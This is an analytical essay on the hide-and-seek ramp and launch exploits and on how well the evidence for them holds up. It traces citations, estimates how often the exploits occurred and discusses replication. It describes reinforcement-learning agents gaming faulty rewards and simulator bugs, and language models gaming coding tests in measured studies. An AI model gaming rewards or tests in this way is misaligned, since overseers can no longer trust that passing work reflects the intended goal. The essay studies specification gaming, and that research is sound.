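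Their own experiments provide more systematic evidence. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and scored the same agents on the reward they cared about. In five of the nine cases, this true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability. In one traffic simulation, they wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge onto a highway, but those with larger networks learned to stop before merging, which kept the other traffic fast and left their own passengers stuck.

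The same paper has a case much closer to the ramp exploits. In Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. Although the study was designed to measure reward hacking, Pan and colleagues describe this bug only as an anecdote, in two sentences, and don't report how many agents exploited it.

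In a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Rudner and Toner mention simulated robots that exploit bugs to move in physically impossible ways, such as by "surfing" on boxes. The hide-and-seek agents were not robots in any ordinary sense, and they could surf because of how OpenAI chose to make agents move, not because of a bug. Ramp removal would have been a better example, and it appears in the part of OpenAI's post that their endnote links to.

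They also cite the case, unusually, as an example of what policymakers need not worry about. Exploits of simulator bugs, they write, usually become obvious long before a system is deployed, which makes them "less relevant for high-level decision-makers". They are more concerned about slow failures that tests don't reveal, such as a recommendation system that is meant to keep users engaged and learns to show some of them extremist material. The OpenAI case is consistent with this view, since the team noticed the ramp exploits in a simulation, where they could hurt nobody.

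Dharna and colleagues give hide-and-seek its own subsection, the first in a group of cases about weaknesses in the environment. They use it to argue that designing an environment is "often an iterative process", because agents kept finding new exploits after the team had fixed endless running. Like Rudner and Toner, they call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but they also quote OpenAI's explanation that it comes from how agents apply forces to themselves.

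In their account of ramp removal, which looks like a quotation from OpenAI, the later authors added the part in square brackets about pushing the ramp into a corner at just the right angle so that it goes through the wall. They also quote OpenAI as writing "the contact physics of MuJoCo", with "of MuJoCo" outside the brackets, but the caption as reproduced by Packt Hub and Krakovna's list doesn't name the simulator. Adding the name doesn't distort the meaning, but anyone who copies the passage without its brackets will attribute to OpenAI an explanation that its caption doesn't contain.

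These citations don't corroborate one another, because they all trace back to OpenAI's post or paper. Krakovna, who keeps the list, also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*. The corner and the angle probably come from Jeff Clune, the co-author whom Dharna and colleagues credit alongside OpenAI's post. Clune read OpenAI's paper but didn't help write it, though both details may well be right, since press accounts from 2019 also describe ramps going through walls.

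### Two clips and two captions

Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is a useful comparison because it examines an anecdote with poor evidence behind it. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. Branwen traced written versions back to 1992 and found that they contradict one another. In some, the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, and in others, tanks from empty forest. The network relies on the weather in some versions, the angle of the shadows in others, and the way the film was developed in one. Nobody could produce an original report, and Branwen concludes that the story probably grew out of a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s.

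The evidence for the ramp exploits is much stronger. The researchers who ran the experiment described both exploits under their own names on the day they published the results, and included a video clip of each. The wording has hardly changed in seven years, apart from the added detail about corners and walls. There is no good reason to doubt that both exploits happened.

It is much harder to say how often the exploits happened. OpenAI claims in its caption that seekers "learn" to launch themselves, but a clip shows only that something happened at least once. Over 458 million games, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per game would happen more than 400 times, even if no agent had learned to cause it.

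There is some reason to think the exploits were more common than that, because people can watch only a tiny share of so many games. If the team watched 1,000 games chosen at random, it would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event and a 63% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event. So if someone noticed a launch by chance, launches were probably not extremely rare. OpenAI didn't report how it found the clips, and this reasoning fails if the team searched for unusual games, for instance by sorting them by score.

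It is also unclear which version of the game the clips show. OpenAI introduces the surprising behaviours by mentioning "many lessons learned along the way to this result". One of these behaviours, endless running, certainly comes from a version without the final penalty. The ramp exploits may also come from earlier versions, in which case they may never have occurred in the training runs the paper reports.

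The record is better for the six main stages. Baker and colleagues trained the agents three separate times and plotted each run. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked, in the preparation phase and over the whole game, so a reader can see ramp movement rise when seekers start using ramps. Three runs is not many, but it is enough to show that the sequence was not a fluke of a single run.

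The same measurements can't reveal the ramp exploits. A ramp that hiders shove out of the arena travels about as far as one they drag to the edge and lock. Removing ramps might lower the number of locked ramps, but so would hiders running out of time to lock them. Baker and colleagues concede that such statistics can be ambiguous, and that the distance agents move doesn't show their direction. The paper has no plot of how high seekers rose.

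Counting the exploits would have been easy. The simulator tracks the position of every object at every step, so a short script could flag each game where a ramp ends up outside the walls or a seeker rises well above the top of a ramp with no box underneath. Running it on agents saved at different points in training would show when each exploit appeared, how common it became, and whether it lasted. OpenAI had little reason to do this in 2019, when it was studying tool use and the exploits were a side note at the end of a blog post.

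Similar cases elsewhere make the captions easier to believe. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes simulated soft robots from 2013 that sank into the floor between time steps, before the simulator detected the collision, and gained free energy from the force that pushed them out again. One possible explanation of the ramp launch is similar. In another entry, from 2015, a creature that was supposed to cling to a ceiling found a bug that snapped it out of bounds, much as the ramps left the arena. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures in the early 1990s, warned in a 1994 paper quoted by Branwen that bugs which leak energy "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". These cases make it likely that agents trained for hundreds of millions of games would find a similar exploit, but they don't show how often OpenAI's agents did.

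### Repeating the experiment

OpenAI released part of what an outsider would need to check the results. *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* contains the arenas and several saved policies, which are trained agents that anyone can load and watch. OpenAI has since archived the code and does not expect to update it. It tested the software only on Mac OS X and Ubuntu 16.04 with Python 3.6, all now old.

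The easiest test would be to watch the saved agents. They no longer learn, so they will launch themselves or push out ramps only if they were still doing so when OpenAI saved them. Seeing them do this regularly would confirm the caption, but never seeing it would not refute the caption, because the exploit might have occurred at an earlier stage or in a different arena.

Training new agents is much harder. It requires a large amount of play, for which OpenAI used the same large-scale training system as for OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2. The result also depends on a second network, which estimated each agent's future reward during training and could see the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues limited this network to what the agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use on the same computing budget. A team that limited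 the network in this way might wrongly conclude that the published result was false.

On the page where users report problems with OpenAI's code, someone asked on 7 May 2024 whether anyone could reproduce the hide-and-seek training. In 2022, another user had reported errors from just running the environment files. These posts suggest that the release alone doesn't make the experiment easy to repeat, though they don't prove that it can't be repeated.

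A rebuilt version would also need the right physics, because the ramp exploits seem to depend on how the simulator and its settings handle a ramp pressed against a wall. If agents in another physics engine never pushed a ramp through a wall, the most likely explanation would be that the engine was better at keeping objects from passing through walls. The six stages depend mainly on the rules of the game, so they might well reappear in a different simulator.

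The recent version in *AgentGarten* is even further from a replication. It has one hider and one seeker, and the hider arranges the arena before the seeker takes its turn. Pretrained models play both roles by writing short Python programs, in rounds of five games. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within about 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within about 50 games). One seeker's leap from a ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

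The report on *AgentGarten* describes no physics exploits, but little can be concluded from that. There were only fifty games, and an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance per game would turn up in that many only about 5% of the time. The learning method is also different. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, including a lucky collision that no one would have thought to try. A model that reviews its games in writing is more likely to look for a better place to put the ramp, although it could still write down a bug as a useful trick. The researchers were demonstrating a way to build and render virtual worlds, and they don't report searching for exploits.

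### After direct measurement

Researchers can now study specification gaming in language models without relying on clips. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, set a coding task in which they know which test expects a wrong answer, so they can check every attempt and calculate how often a model games the task. They can repeat the task with another model or different instructions and compare the rates. These rates are much better evidence than anything from hide-and-seek for claims about how common specification gaming is, or whether it is getting worse.

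In an experiment of that kind, the researchers plant the wrong test themselves, so a sceptic can object that they set a trap for the model. That objection doesn't apply to the ramp exploits, because OpenAI's team put ramps in the arena for an ordinary purpose. Partly for this reason, Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged demonstrations and looked for behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else. Hide-and-seek meets that condition, which makes it a reasonable example of how a designer can overlook a flaw that agents then find during training.
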